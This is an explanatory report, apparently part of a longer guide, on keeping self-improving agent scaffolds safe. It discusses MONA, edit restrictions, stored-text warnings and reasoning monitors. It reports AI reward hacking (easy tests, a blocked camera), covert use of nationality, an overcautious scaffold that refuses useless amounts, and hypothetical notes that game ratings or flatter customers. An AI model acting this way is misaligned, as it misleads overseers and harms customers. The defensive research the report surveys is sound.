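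The last row shows how scoring a search on safety can favor safe but useless answers. That scaffold tended to answer questions outside its domain with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The researchers excluded scaffolds like this before choosing the best one. Otherwise, it would have won by 126.4 to 86.0 on the sum of capability and safety, and even with helpfulness added, by 176.0 to 172.8.

A minimum requirement avoids this problem, because a high score on one measure can't make up for failing another. A rule that scaffolds must reach 75% on helpfulness would have removed the one that kept refusing and left the other three. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), the paper that introduced SICA, suggests requiring each new agent to pass safety tests before it edits the next one.

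When Rosser and Foerster selected for capability alone, safety rose slightly, so their search didn't repeat the loss of refusals seen with AFlow. But their safety test used separate prompts, so it wouldn't detect harm that appears only after an agent has built up notes over many sessions.

### Judging a change before its results are known

If the unwanted effect occurs in later sessions, the designer can score each session only on its own results. This isn't always enough, because Krueger and colleagues' learners sometimes cooperated with their future selves even when the score covered a single step. The designer may also have to separate each version from the users it has influenced, as context swapping does. A search that scores sessions this way will discard notes whose benefits come in later sessions.

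MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a way of training models that tries to keep some of those benefits. At each step, training maximizes

immediate reward + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing its results. The model can still learn to take actions for their later effects, but only in ways the overseer expects to help.

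Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- Programming: a model wrote tests and then code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.
- Loans: a model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favorably, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had "very little disposable income". Models trained with MONA didn't use nationality.
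- Boxes: a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and score with both boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The approval must not depend on real outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model would take nationality into account.

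### Approval in a search over text

A text search could use the same idea by having a judge read each proposed note and predict its later effects. In the earlier example, the agent solves 60% of problems in the first session with note A and only 45% with note B, but it does better with B after that. The results don't show whether B has the agent record useful account details or drives away customers with difficult problems by making them fill in a long form.

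A judge who reads the notes can tell the two versions of B apart. Recording account details would plausibly help in later sessions, so the judge might predict a gain of 0.10 in each of the next three. The version that records them then scores 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 and beats A's 0.60. The judge has no reason to expect the form to help solve anyone's problem, so the version with the form scores 0.45 and loses to A.

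Some of MONA's protection wouldn't carry over to this kind of search. Farquhar and colleagues prove that their objective gives an agent no incentive to control later rewards, but the proof applies to training a model's individual actions. A search copies whole versions of the agent, and a version's score may reflect what it did to customers the day before.

Later results can also influence the search through the proposer. If the proposer reads a month of transcripts in which ratings rose after difficult customers left, it can use them to write a more persuasive case for the form. The judge would then be approving a plan based on those results. Preventing this would require limiting which records the proposer reads, but reflective methods like GEPA depend heavily on such records.

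Another difficulty is the size of each change. Farquhar and colleagues advise taking steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A judge can probably assess a one-line note, but would struggle with a rewrite like the 195-line prompt that GEPA produced in an earlier experiment. The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues all trained models or simple simulated agents, so how well approval would work in a text search is untested.

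Rewarding approval also makes the search lose good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. If the retailer's judge failed to see the value of recording account details, the search would keep A, which solves 2.10 problems per customer over four sessions instead of 2.25, about 7% fewer. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems and would first try closer monitoring. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

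### Restricting and undoing edits

An agent that can edit its scaffold might delete safety rules written there. The system in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore keeps all its safeguards where the agent can't change them. A fixed interface runs the agent, and a separate check rejects edits to anything except the scaffold. The proposer has limited network access, and a scan checks the test records for reward hacking. The paper recommends reviewing the evolved code before real use, and keeping safeguards outside the scaffold there too.

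The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents also don't let agents change the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say they fixed the rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine because of limited computing, and they acknowledge that fixing it in Hyperagents limits how far the system can improve itself. The restriction seems to have made little difference so far, since agents that could rewrite the rule didn't produce a better one than the handwritten version.

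Both systems restrict what an edited agent can do while it runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents worked in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access, and Zhang and colleagues didn't deploy them in real development environments. Hyperagents ran in containers with limited memory and computing power and no general access to outside networks. These measures limit damage during the search but don't change which edits the search favors.

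If a bad edit gets through, a record of each version's ancestry lets developers find and remove every descendant that inherited it. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps such a record for rollback and later analysis. Hyperagents also logs every prompt, tool call, output and code change. Rollback restores the text but can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as paying a refund.

Reviewing edits before they take effect would prevent some of this damage. The search in the Darwin Gödel Machine tested and stored new agents without anyone reviewing them first. People could read all 80 edits from one run, but Zhang and colleagues warn that self-improving systems may come to change faster than people can audit them. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* treats human oversight as a key safeguard, but calls it clearly inadequate on its own for systems that also update the model's weights.

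One compromise is to require approval only for changes to standing instructions, because these affect every session. Das and colleagues found that failures after such changes often occurred because a rule about what to do "always" or in "all future" tasks took priority over an earlier safety instruction. A reviewer could look for such wording, but a search that keeps only approved edits also favors edits that look harmless. Node 114's switch to a "structured format" might well have been approved.

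### Warning the agent about its own text

After a search has kept a piece of text, the designer can still change how the agent uses it. Shao and colleagues tried doing this with short instructions. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as "for reference only" and to make an independent decision. For the step in the AFlow workflow that chooses among three answers, the added instruction was to pay attention to safety.

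| Stored text | Measure | Without it | With it | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding strategies | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memories of rated interactions | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

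For AFlow, "without it" means the original workflow. The instructions recovered between about 20% and 38% of the lost safety, depending on the measure. The result for AFlow is especially weak. If each of the three attempts refused as often as the original workflow did, at least 36.3% of requests would have a refusal to choose from. The system refused only 13.1% of requests, so the choosing step must often have passed over a refusal even after the warning.

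An instruction helped much more when agents were turning outside software into tools. Shao and colleagues told the agents to assess each project and reject it if it seemed unsafe. The refusal rate for projects with hidden malicious code rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so almost a third still got through. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning the code of tools that agents write themselves, then having a model check it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new context, but they didn't test this.

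These instructions are very easy to add, but they are stored text, so a search that can edit them may remove them if they lower the score.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues found that agents that updated themselves carried risky information into their plans in 52.5% of reasoning records, compared with 27.9% for agents that didn't. They then built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and is meant to stop harmful outputs. One statistical classifier flags suspicious records and another picks out the risky parts. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then classifies the risk as still active or already corrected by the agent.

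On 192 records set aside for testing, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe records. It caught 90.0% of the harmful outputs when the agent could change its standing instructions, 88.9% when it could change its memory, and only 54.8% when it could change its tools and skills. A faulty tool can cause harm even if the agent's reasoning looks harmless. Together, the totals and percentages imply that tools and skills account for 19 of the 23 misses and that the figure for standing instructions comes from just 10 cases.

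False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be rarer. If 1% of 10,000 sessions would produce a harmful output, the monitor, at the same error rates, would stop about 71 of those 100 outputs and wrongly flag about 960 safe sessions. That is more than 13 false alarms for each harmful output stopped.

The monitor also needs access to the model's reasoning. Das and colleagues tested it only on Kimi K2.5, because Grok 4.3's full reasoning is encrypted and GPT-5.6 Luna provides only short summaries.

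If the score counted the monitor's warnings, the search would favor text that avoids warnings, including text that merely hides the problem. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. The same can happen if the monitor only blocks outputs, because a blocked conversation will probably get a poor rating. To reduce this effect, the retailer could leave blocked conversations out of the averages and drop any version that causes too many of them, though this limit would still somewhat favor versions that evade the monitor.

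### Which notes would the retailer stop?

Different remedies would stop different notes in the retailer's case:

| Remedy | Unwanted note | Why the remedy helps |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the scoring rules | End difficult conversations before they are long enough to count | The proposer can't read the minimum length and write a note to exploit it |
| Test on fresh conversations | Answers for the particular orders used in testing | The answers don't help with new orders |
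| Limit unjustified refunds in the score | Refund anyone who sounds annoyed | High ratings can't make up for exceeding the limit |
| Assign returning customers at random | Make customers with difficult problems fill in a long form | All versions benefit equally when those customers leave |
| Judge notes before seeing later results | The same long form | The judge sees no way for it to solve more problems |
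| Send surveys from software the agent can't edit | Send the survey only to customers who say thank you | Every customer gets the survey |
| Require approval for standing instructions | Never ask customers to confirm a change | A reviewer can see that the rule would also cover cancellations |
| Treat notes as reference only | This customer prefers to skip identity checks | The agent may still check when someone asks to change the bank details |
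| Monitor the agent's reasoning | Include full account details in every reply | The monitor may catch the plan before the agent sends the message |

A stored tool that issues refunds without checking the order could get past the reasoning monitor. The retailer would need to test the tool's code or have its payment software reject refunds that don't match an order.

A note that tells the agent to agree whenever a customer blames the courier could get past everything in the table. It sounds sympathetic, breaks no obvious rule and can raise the rating in a single conversation, so shortening the horizon doesn't help. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix this kind of flattery either. To stop it, the retailer would have to check the agent's statements against delivery records and keep a note only if those statements are accurate.
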